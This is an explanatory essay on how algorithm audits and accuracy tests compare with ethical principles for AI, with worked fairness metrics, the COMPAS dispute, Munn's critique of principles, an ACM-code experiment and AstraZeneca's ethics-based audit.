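# Algorithm audits and accuracy tests compared with ethical principles for AI

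## What algorithm audits, accuracy tests and ethical principles are

An algorithm audit is a systematic check of an algorithmic system against a stated claim, standard or expectation. The system might be a hiring tool, search engine, face recognition program or chatbot, and the expectation might come from a law, a vendor's marketing or someone's view of what is fair. An accuracy test is narrower and measures how often a system's outputs match known correct answers. An ethical principle is a general statement of a value, such as fairness or transparency, that AI ought to respect. All three serve people who want AI systems to treat others well, but auditors and testers examine a particular system, while people drafting a principle usually have no particular system in mind.

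The boundaries between these three categories are loose. A group at the University of Pennsylvania asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about abortion law, then compared thousands of replies with a data set of the law in each US state. That was an accuracy test, with the law as its ground truth (the answers that testers treat as correct when they count errors). Yet the group's leader, Danaé Metaxa, lists it among the lab's audits in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). An auditor can also use an ethical principle as the standard, which makes the audit ethics-based.

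### Where auditing came from

Algorithm audits take much of their method from social scientists who wanted to measure discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed communities for evidence of racial discrimination. No statute yet protected civil rights, so the groups could use the evidence only to persuade, and some later met with the organisations they had studied. In the 1970s the Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits that sent people to look for homes and compared how sellers and landlords treated them. Later researchers mostly switched to correspondence studies, which replace the testers with invented applicants on paper. In a well-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four CVs to each of over 1,300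 newspaper job advertisements, varied the signals of race, and found that employers called the Black applicants back less often.

This design is useful because the researcher sets the applicant's apparent race and keeps the rest of the CV the same, so a gap in callbacks is hard to attribute to anything else. But its scope is narrow. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of hiring in which only 13 looked as far as the job offer, although substantial further discrimination happened after the callback.

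Businesses carried out an early audit of software. American Airlines developed SABRE, a booking system for travel agents, in 1960. Rival airlines noticed that their flights kept going missing from its search results, and they compiled data on the pattern. According to Metaxa, the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983, the airline's president replied that bias in its own favour was the reason for building the system, and the Board eventually banned what it called "display bias". Academic work came much later. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first papers to about ten years earlier. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) credits the first overview of methods to Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who described reading a system's code, scraping its outputs, paying users to test it, and running "sock puppets", programs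 that pose as users. Of the 62 audits Bandy reviewed, 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets.

Most people associate the word "audit" with accountants, and *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) traces algorithm audits partly to finance and information security. But Metaxa points out that a company under financial audit must hand over its data, whereas AI auditors typically work from the outside without the company's cooperation. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit schemes in other fields, from nursing home inspections to organic food labels. Nearly all had specific standards to audit against, and every one gave the auditor some way to see confidential information, but outside auditors of AI often have neither.

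Much of the disagreement over the term comes from these mixed origins. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) follows accounting practice, in which an audit requires formal access to the system and ends in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. Raji and colleagues likewise note that checks by journalists, academics and non-profits conventionally fall outside the term, even though such people produced some of the most striking findings of algorithmic bias. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, include any independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, so long as its aim is accountability. On that basis they gathered 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, some of them commentary on auditing itself. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes a 2026 book co-written by Metaxa that defines an audit as "a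 rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that concern a system.

The broad sense is more useful here, since the strict sense would exclude SABRE and most of what outsiders have found since. But a loose definition makes a company's claim to have passed an audit hard to verify. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a scan of 438 people and 189 organisations in or near the field, warned that audits "remain poorly defined". To judge such a claim, a reader has to know who did the audit and what they had access to.

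### Who audits, and with what access

In an internal audit, an organisation that builds or uses a system has its own staff check it. In an external audit, someone outside the organisation checks the system, with or without the organisation's consent. Some external audits are commissioned, which means the organisation being audited (the auditee) hires the auditor. Others are uninvited, and the academics, journalists or campaigners who carry them out choose which systems to audit.

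The literature's usual labels (first-, second- and third-party) don't match this distinction, and writers define them differently. When a software vendor pays a consultancy to check its product, *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls that a second-party audit and keeps "third-party" for auditors with no contractual tie to the developer. Raji and colleagues observe that some people would call the same consultancy a third party. Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contract as an internal auditor. A vendor can therefore advertise a report it paid for as a "third-party audit".

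Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, looks at what the company controls: whether it chooses the systems, limits the questions and decides what becomes public. This is a better guide than any of the labels. Raji and colleagues describe what can go wrong when the company has this control. HireVue, which sells hiring software, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it, and publication went through the company, which led to conflicting accounts of the result. Mandatory audits have the same problem, because laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools generally leave the audited company to hire its own auditor. Uninvited auditors have no client to answer to, but Birhane and colleagues note that they struggle to get information, lack legal protection and risk retaliation from the company.

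How much access an auditor has is separate from how independent the auditor is. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while handling an input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts the ability to train the model further as part of white-box access, and adds two more categories. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, for example the probabilities from which a language model picks its next word. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. White-box access does not necessarily include outside-the-box access,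 since an auditor could have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it learned from.

### Where accuracy tests came from

Accuracy tests come from product testing, in which a laboratory puts competing goods through the same trial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for checking the developers of the most capable models, distinguishes evaluation, which measures the properties of a system, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An accuracy test alone is evaluation, but it becomes part of an audit when someone compares the result with a claim or a standard.

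A long-running example is the Face Recognition Vendor Test of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vendors submit their algorithms, and the agency runs them on photographs of people whose identities it knows. Unlike marketing figures, the results can be compared across vendors. But for years, Raji and colleagues write, the agency did not measure differences between demographic groups. The tests were not wrong about what they measured, but the results were never split by group. It ​became known only in 2019, after the academic audit Gender Shades had shown such differences in commercial face analysis, that the algorithms misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

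The Pennsylvania abortion test shows the same thing with newer systems. Accuracy averaged around 78% across the 50 states but ranged from 99% in Vermont to 44% in North Dakota. The chatbots were least accurate in the states with the most restrictive laws.

### The basic measures

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the tool selects or advances, which is 0.5 for the men and 0.4 for the women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

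Under the four-fifths rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally suggests adverse impact, meaning that the selection practice works against a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio here is exactly four-fifths, or 0.8, so the tool narrowly passes. If it had selected 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

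A margin of one applicant is small, and the ratio does not account for chance. If the tool favoured neither sex, a gap of ten or more between two groups of this size would still occur about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants in each group, and 500 and 400 selected, the ratio is again 0.8, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

The rule's official standing is also in doubt. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US law on job discrimination, wants to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review wrote in 2026 that the change was not yet final, and that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Anyone could still use the rule's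 arithmetic, and the Commission says the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

Selection rates show who got through, but they do not show whether the tool chose well. For that an auditor needs ground truth. Suppose that 50 of the men and 50 of the women were in fact qualified, and that the tool's decisions fell out like this:

| Applicant and decision | Correct or incorrect | Men | Women |
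|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | Correct | 40 | 30 |
| Unqualified, selected | Incorrect (false positive) | 10 | 10 |
| Qualified, rejected | Incorrect (false negative) | 10 | 20 |
| Unqualified, rejected | Correct | 40 | 40 |
| All applicants | | 100 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that a system wrongly flags as positive. In this example, it is the share of unqualified applicants that the tool selects, which is 10 out of 50 (0.2) for each sex. The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the system misses. The tool rejects 10 out of 50 qualified men (0.2) and 20 out of 50 qualified women (0.4), so a qualified woman is twice as likely as a qualified man to be wrongly rejected, even though the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

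A tool can also select men and women at different rates without making any errors. If only 40 of the women had been qualified, and the tool had picked exactly those 40 along with the 50 qualified men, the impact ratio would still be 0.8. Selection rates and error rates measure different things, and often only one is available. An employer's records show whom the tool rejected but seldom how those people would have done in the job, which is a large part of why auditors of hiring tools rely on selection rates. Testers of face recognition count errors because they know whose face is in each picture.

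Error rates also depend on settings. Vecchione and colleagues recount a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's face recognition product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. The testers had used the product's default confidence threshold of 80%. Amazon objected that they should have used 99%, which it recommended for public safety uses. A higher threshold yields fewer false positives (wrong matches) and more false negatives (missed matches), so both sides could be right about their own setting, and the unresolved question was which setting the police would use.

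### The wave of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had one of its own. They grouped the contents under eleven values, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022), which compared principles by country, also found transparency, fairness and privacy among the frequent ones.

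The documents probably agree less than the counts suggest. Jobin and colleagues' fairness category includes equality, diversity, accessibility and redress, so a document that promises non-discrimination and one that promises a way to appeal both count toward the 68. Nearly all the documents favoured transparency, but they differed over whether developers should disclose source code, data use, limitations or something else. They also differed over how to achieve it. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, and proposals for technical solutions mostly from the private sector. This is roughly what one would expect, since companies would be the ones audited. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), another comparison of guidelines, found only four that addressed certification of AI products.

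Some critics, among them Luke Munn, have concluded that such principles are useless. The hiring table shows why this criticism carries weight. To check a tool for fairness, somebody has to operationalise the principle, which means turning it into something measurable or enforceable, and the word "fairness" does not specify whether to compare selection rates, false positive rates or false negative rates. The tool narrowly passes on the first, treats men and women alike on the second, and does much worse for women on the third. But auditors cannot choose between these measures from the numbers alone either. They need an expectation to audit against, and Diakopoulos lists ethical principles as one source of such expectations, along with regulations and technical standards.

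It is unclear what a principle can do that an audit cannot, beyond supplying the standard. It is also unclear how much an audit can establish about a system, given who ran it and what they could see, and when a finding changes how anyone builds or uses the system. On the last question, Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the impact of outside scrutiny was "undeniable", and pointed to lawsuits, moratoriums and redesigned algorithms. Two years later, Birhane and colleagues, including Raji, surveyed the field more widely and found impact of that kind "fairly uncommon".

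## The argument over whether principles can guide AI development

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, gives three reasons why ethical principles have failed to reduce the harm that AI does. The principles are meaningless because people disagree about what the terms mean, isolated because AI companies and university courses mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them carries no penalty. Munn also argues that the principles are dangerous as well as useless, because in "a zero-sum world" they take money and expertise away from better work, including accuracy testing and auditing.

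These claims don't stand or fall together. A principle could be vague and still have legal force, or perfectly clear and have none.

### Contested terms

One of Munn's examples is beneficence, or doing good. The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles from 2018, asks AI developers to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, yet computing adds to carbon emissions that harm many of them. Sustainability is just as unclear, since the oil and gas industry also uses the term to promote AI. A company can define such a term to suit a product it has already designed, and then announce that it has met the principle.

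Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes fairness and dignity as "essentially contested concepts". People can reason carefully and in good faith and still give incompatible accounts of them, because the accounts rest on different political and philosophical beliefs. Signatories who agree on the word "fairness" can therefore disagree when someone has to put it into practice.

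Ethical principles do rely on contested terms, but a contested term can still have meaning. Courts apply terms such as "reasonable care" every day, and their precedents gradually narrow them. Mittelstadt describes something similar in medicine, where doctors seldom reason directly from high-level principles and mostly follow institutional policies and earlier cases that spell the principles out. Defenders of guidelines add that a guideline can leave a term's definition open and still require a developer to choose one, publish it and give reasons, which an outsider can check. Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, also sees advantages in guidelines, and treats conflicts between values such as accuracy and privacy as a problem for decision-makers to work through.

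A company required to choose a definition can publish a self-serving one, which weakens the requirement. But the published definition still gives an auditor something to check the system against.

### Industry and training

Munn argues that AI developers work in an "ethically empty milieu". The evidence includes a survey of more than 200 experienced women in Silicon Valley, 60% of whom reported unwanted sexual advances. This shows how the industry treats its staff, but it is only indirect evidence of whether engineers think about the people their systems affect. The evidence on training is more relevant, and later work supports it. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, which found that respondents widely recognized transparency, accountability and privacy as core principles, but few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.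 According to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), universities still had no specific guidelines for teaching AI ethics.

Munn goes further in claiming that ethical dilemmas "never even enter the frame", which is probably too strong. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) summarises surveys in which developers generally understood at least some of the ethical implications of their work but felt pressure to put performance first. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) describes several points at which ethical concerns get lost. People may not notice a problem, or they may notice it but find that other considerations outweigh it or that something blocks them from acting. Even when a safeguard is included in the design, the organisation may later narrow it or fail to maintain it. Ethics training mainly helps people notice problems. It can't give developers the authority they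 need to act on a problem when a deadline is put first.

Many AI documents have converged on principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Mittelstadt doubts that these principles can work as well in AI as they do in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to serve the patient's interests, whereas an AI company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long history in which scandals led to new rules. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. Over that time the profession built ethics committees and review boards that translate principles into daily practice, and AI has no proven equivalent. Finally, a doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional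 body can usually keep working.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than Munn's, that principles don't work alone. Mittelstadt recommends adding independent ethical auditing, licences for developers of high-risk systems such as police face recognition, and more attention to the conduct of organisations than to individual engineers. The history also gives some reason for patience. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847, more than a century before the Belmont Report, while most AI principles were about five years old when Munn dismissed them. But AI developers have no equivalent of a doctor's patient, and time alone won't change that. A hiring tool, for example, serves an employer, whose interests often differ from the applicant's.

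### Penalties

Munn cites, as an example of a toothless arrangement, an external council that Google announced in 2019 to review its projects against its AI principles. The council would have had no power to veto a project. Thilo Hagendorff reaches a similar verdict in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, where he asks whether guidelines affect decisions in AI development and answers, "No, most often not."

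Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines. Privacy and fairness appeared in 18 each and accountability in 17, while only three covered whistleblower protection and two covered hidden resources and labour, such as energy and low-paid data labelling. Hagendorff observes that the popular values are those for which engineers have technical fixes or expect to find them. This is a good criticism of what the documents contain, but a count of topics cannot show what a company did after it published its principles. For that, Hagendorff relies on an experiment in which a professional code of ethics made no significant difference to software developers' answers, and on an argument about commercial incentives. An earlier version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* describes its approach to the question as theoretical.

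Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of codes of conduct in other fields, which found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes did have an effect where organisations enforced them and made them part of the culture. So Munn is right about unenforced codes, but this is a reason to enforce them rather than abandon them.

Principles can also gain penalties by becoming law. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) credits early statements of principle with informing the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU AI Act. The EU adopted the Act, which carries fines, two years after Munn's paper. Critics reply that principles delayed such laws. Munn cites Paul Nemitz, who regards the focus on ethics as a clever corporate move to put off regulation. Mittelstadt agrees that voluntary commitments give policymakers a reason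 not to regulate. The same documents could have delayed legislation and then shaped its content, but nobody can observe how quickly the EU would have acted without them.

Audits have the same weakness as lists of principles, since neither carries the power to fine anyone. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that little ensures an organisation will change its algorithm after an audit, and quotes the scholar Mona Sloane, who calls such audits "toothless".

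### Whether effort is zero-sum

Munn's claim about cost holds only if the people who write principles would otherwise be testing systems. Munn gives no figures on spending or staff, and what is known about these people counts against the claim. Nicholas Diakopoulos, Solon Barocas and Christo Wilson all helped to draft *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, one of the documents in Hagendorff's comparison. Diakopoulos and Barocas have both written about auditing, and Wilson co-wrote audits of Uber and of search engines for CVs.

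*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* reports the criticism that producing frameworks has distracted people from applying them. More than 80 documents already repeat much the same values, so writing another is probably a poor use of time, though the first few may still have been worth writing.

Munn's preferred work also depends on principles. One example is the framework for internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which lets developers check at each stage how well their work matches "organizational principles". Munn says such work aims for transparency and accountability, which are themselves among the most common principles. 12 of Hagendorff's 22 guidelines already discuss human oversight, control or auditing.

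### Why measurement cannot supply the standard

An audit needs a standard, and one can prove that measurement alone won't supply one for fairness. Munn criticises Hagendorff for suggesting that fairness is easy to express mathematically. The proof shows that Munn is right, but it is also a problem for Munn's hope that narrower, measurable goals could replace ethics.

Suppose a tool flags some members of a group as positive, which might mean "qualified" or "likely to reoffend". Four quantities describe how it does:

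- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who are actual positives.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the tool flags. It equals one minus the false negative rate.
- FPR is the false positive rate, or the share of actual negatives flagged.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are actual positives. It measures how far one can trust a flag.

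As a share of the whole group, the correctly flagged people make up p × TPR and the wrongly flagged people make up (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the correctly flagged share divided by the total flagged share:

PPV = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and collecting the terms that contain FPR gives

PPV × (1 − p) × FPR = (1 − PPV) × p × TPR

and dividing both sides by PPV × (1 − p) gives

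FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The base rate (p), PPV and TPR together determine the false positive rate, which is p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR. Suppose the base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, and a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and a TPR of 0.8 in both. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
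|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 500 | 200 |
| Actual negatives | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| TPR | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| FPR | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of actual positives in each. Yet an actual negative in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. An engineer could close this gap only by creating another. For example, if the tool flagged 120 more actual negatives in group B, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20%, but half of the flags in group B would be wrong.

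Chouldechova (2017) used this formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with the same PPV and TPR for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Both sides calculated correctly but disagreed about which measure mattered. The formula also doesn't correct for bias in the base rates. Reoffending here means a new arrest or charge, so if the police arrest one group more readily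 for the same conduct, part of the gap in base rates comes from policing.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They required that a given score indicate the same probability in each group, that actual positives have the same average score in each group, and that actual negatives do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The result also applies to human decision-makers, so a court would face the same trade-off if it stopped using software.

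The conflict can be mild. With base rates of 50% and 48%, the tool in the example would have false positive rates of 20% and about 18.5%, which many people would accept. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 study which found that a tool can often come close to meeting several criteria at once, and more easily as models improve. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal PPV and equal error rates can hold together when people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Given the formula, an imperfect tool could meet both criteria only if the change in behaviour made the base rates equal.

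A longer list of tests doesn't solve the problem either. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, proved that if the data of two groups differ at all, a system that passes any finite list of fairness criteria will fail some other criterion. Nobody may care about that criterion, but the mathematics doesn't determine which criteria people should care about.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests how one might choose a measure. If a medical screening test only triggers a second look, a missed case may matter most, which favours equal false negative rates. If a court uses a score to detain people, a false positive means jailing someone who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. Choosing a measure involves a moral judgment about what each error does to a person. Auditors make that judgment, knowingly or not, unless the law prescribes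 the measure, in which case legislators have made it.

Choosing a measure requires a more specific ethical principle than "fairness", such as the principle that the state should not expose one group to a greater risk of wrongful detention than another. Few of the published documents come close to that level of detail.

### Audits that take the purpose as given

Some critics think audits are as hollow as Munn thinks principles are. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) make this point through satire in *A Mulching Proposal*. A fictional company uses an algorithm to pick out elderly people with few social ties, whom its drones collect and turn into food. The researchers audit the system and find that it selects 44.6% of white men but only 11.2% of African-American women. (Both figures exclude transgender people, whom the audit counts separately.) The company gathers more data and retrains the model,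 and the rates in every group end up between about 41% and 57%. The rate for white men stays the same, so the system counts as fairer because it kills more of everyone else. It also counts as accountable because each victim gets ten seconds to object.

The satire also applies to principles, because the researchers in the story follow a well-known set of them: fairness, accountability and transparency. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a sequel, extends the satire to systems that developers steer by human values. Its model uses a wide range of values to select whom to turn into slurry, and never to determine whether to do it. But the principle of avoiding harm, which is also among the most common, would have stopped the project. Even a loose reading of it rules out killing people for food, which no comparison of selection rates could do.

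Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, point to a US health algorithm that predicted patients' future costs when the aim was to find those who most needed care. They argue that an audit which begins after an institution has chosen the objective can certify an unequal policy. They call this "bias laundering" because the institution turns a political choice into a technical target, then presents it to the public with an auditor's approval. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision. These are sensible additions, but auditors still need a view about who ought to benefit.

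Metrics can mislead even when nobody disputes the purpose. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates matched. The usual measures then showed parity, but data from audit studies still showed a gap of about 10%.

ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* adds that an auditor hired by the company it audits has a reason to choose measures that the company will pass. In the worked example, the vendor could truthfully report that its tool is equally reliable for both groups and finds the same share of positives in each, and leave out the fourfold gap in false positives. The post concludes that audits give unjust systems false legitimacy, but grants that they are incomplete rather than useless.

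In *Making Algorithms Public*, Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) compare auditing an algorithm to testing a coin. Statistics can show whether the coin is fair, but not whether a coin toss is a fair way to decide the matter. An audit can still help people who object to a system's purpose. The paper gives the example of the Gender Shades audit, which found that commercial face analysis was least accurate for darker-skinned women. The companies treated this as an accuracy problem and promised to fix it. Opponents of police surveillance cited the same findings in their campaigns, and argued that more accurate face recognition could make things worse if the police used it.

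## Experiments, interviews and case studies on what principles change

Hagendorff's doubts about ethical guidelines rest partly on an experiment with software developers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends as a guide to ethical decisions. They recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and, through a paid survey firm, 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

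Participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half (29 students and 49 professionals) were told that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma, by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Seven vignettes drew on questions that programmers had posted in an online forum, on topics such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer. The other four came from an earlier study of corporate codes. One of the four resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions inspections and cheated on them.

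The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. Of the professionals who had seen the code, 21 out of 49 said they would write the test-evading software, compared with 21 out of 56 in the control group. The result didn't change when the researchers left out the few students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

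Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the experiment is good evidence that a short reminder of a code has no large effect on what developers say they would do, but it is weak evidence against a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a study has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 27 percentage points on a single vignette, and a smaller chance after correcting for 11 comparisons, so it would usually miss an improvement of ten points. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics. Nobody in the fictional company enforced the code, whereas the meta-analysis that Mittelstadt cites found effects where organisations enforced theirs.

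A vignette study measures intentions, and people may act differently under pressure from a real manager and a deadline. McNamara and colleagues had hoped to ask developers about their own past decisions, but people in the pilot interviews either couldn't recall any or seemed uncomfortable discussing them. A null result is also not the usual finding. They cite six earlier studies of simulated decisions in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

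The experiment did find one difference. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 who would. The researchers suggest that stories about real scandals may influence developers more than codes do. This is plausible, but the students who knew the story may have differed in other ways, and the professionals' answers can't confirm the pattern because only one of them mentioned the story.

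### What developers say about ethics

Interviews can't isolate the effect of a principle, but they can show how people in a company think about their work. Ville Vakkuri and colleagues carried out several interview studies. For one, they interviewed developers and managers at three Finnish healthcare startups, according to *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

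*Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019) found that individual developers had some ethical concerns about their systems, but their projects didn't take ethics into account. One interviewee said, "Nobody wants to listen to ethics-related technical stuff." The developers thought it was enough to leave responsibility with the user, since the system made no formal diagnosis. They counted only physical harm as harm and believed their systems couldn't cause any. They accepted transparency as a goal but took no formal steps to achieve it.

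The same developers took cybersecurity, data management and error handling seriously. They treated security as standard company protocol and error-free code as a professional duty. So they did act on some values, mostly those already part of their routine.

In another study by the group, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), every respondent agreed that ethics was useful, but they found it theoretical and remote from their work. Regulation was an exception, because it made them more aware of ethical issues and forced them to deal with those issues. *AI Ethics* (2022) cites other researchers' interviews with 21 practitioners, who also found the principles too broad to give tangible guidance.

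These interviews partly support Munn's claim that principles are isolated from the industry, but they don't support the claim that ethical questions never come up. The samples are small, and Vakkuri's interviews date from 2019, when most AI principles were new. Interviewees also can't say what they would have done if nobody had published any principles.

### The AstraZeneca audit

A company can try to make its principles part of its routine by having someone check whether it follows them. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. They sat in on meetings and interviewed 18 people. AstraZeneca had published five principles in November 2020: AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric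 and socially beneficial. In late 2021 it hired a professional services firm to assess how far it had adopted them.

The auditors examined the company's overall governance of AI and looked at selected projects in depth. They questioned staff and read sample documents. One interviewee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The auditors did not review source code or data sets, or test the outputs of any AI system.

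AstraZeneca had also written the standard. Its compliance document turned "fair" into more specific statements, such as "We endeavour to use robust, inclusive datasets". An auditor can ask how a team collected its data, but a team that used a poor dataset could still comply with this statement if it had tried to use a good one.

Several things got in the way:

- Staff disagreed about what counted as AI. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add bureaucracy to methods they had used for years. AstraZeneca settled for a list of examples. A routine statistical test was out of scope, for instance, but an automated test that assigned patients to groups in a clinical trial was in scope.
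- The company had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects they would examine.
- Departments operated independently and understood risk differently. Research staff mostly thought of risks to patients, and commercial staff of financial or contractual risks.
- Some systems came from suppliers. Asked about the training data for one of them, an employee replied, "We don't have access to that data."

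The second problem is probably the most serious for anyone who wants to rely on the result. The company chose which systems were audited, which is one of the things Bogen considers when judging whether an audit is independent.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours. About four full-time staff had also coordinated AstraZeneca's work on AI governance through 2020 and 2021. Around the same time, the company set up a board to review high-risk uses of AI, an internal advisory service and an online playbook for developers. These were parallel initiatives, so they can't be attributed to the audit. But the approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams and gave departments a reason to develop procedures that would demonstrate compliance. One employee worried that preparing for it was taking up too much attention. Even so, parts of the organisation hadn't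 heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived.

So the audit changed what people in the company did, at least for a while. Mökander and Floridi chose to study the obstacles and did not measure effects on AI systems, so it is unknown whether the audit changed any of them. They also acknowledge that an audit of processes can't verify what effects a self-learning system will have over time. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, so the favourable findings call for some caution, though he and Floridi openly report what the auditors left out.

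In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, Yung-Hsuan Wu (2024) uses AstraZeneca to illustrate problems with ethics-based audits in general. Wu calls these audits top-down, because the auditor starts from a fixed list of principles and may overlook risks that the list doesn't cover, and post-hoc, because they take place after developers have built the model. By then, interviews and documents give a tidied account of the work, and the auditor may never learn which alternatives the developers considered or why they rejected them.

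Wu's alternative is an "ethnographic audit trail", a record that an observer keeps while developers work. To show what this might capture, Wu spent October to December 2023 with the AI lab of a foundation that trains diplomats, and watched its staff build a system that writes reports on international conferences. Wu argues that developers' worldviews enter a model at each step, from how they define the problem to which performance measures they choose.

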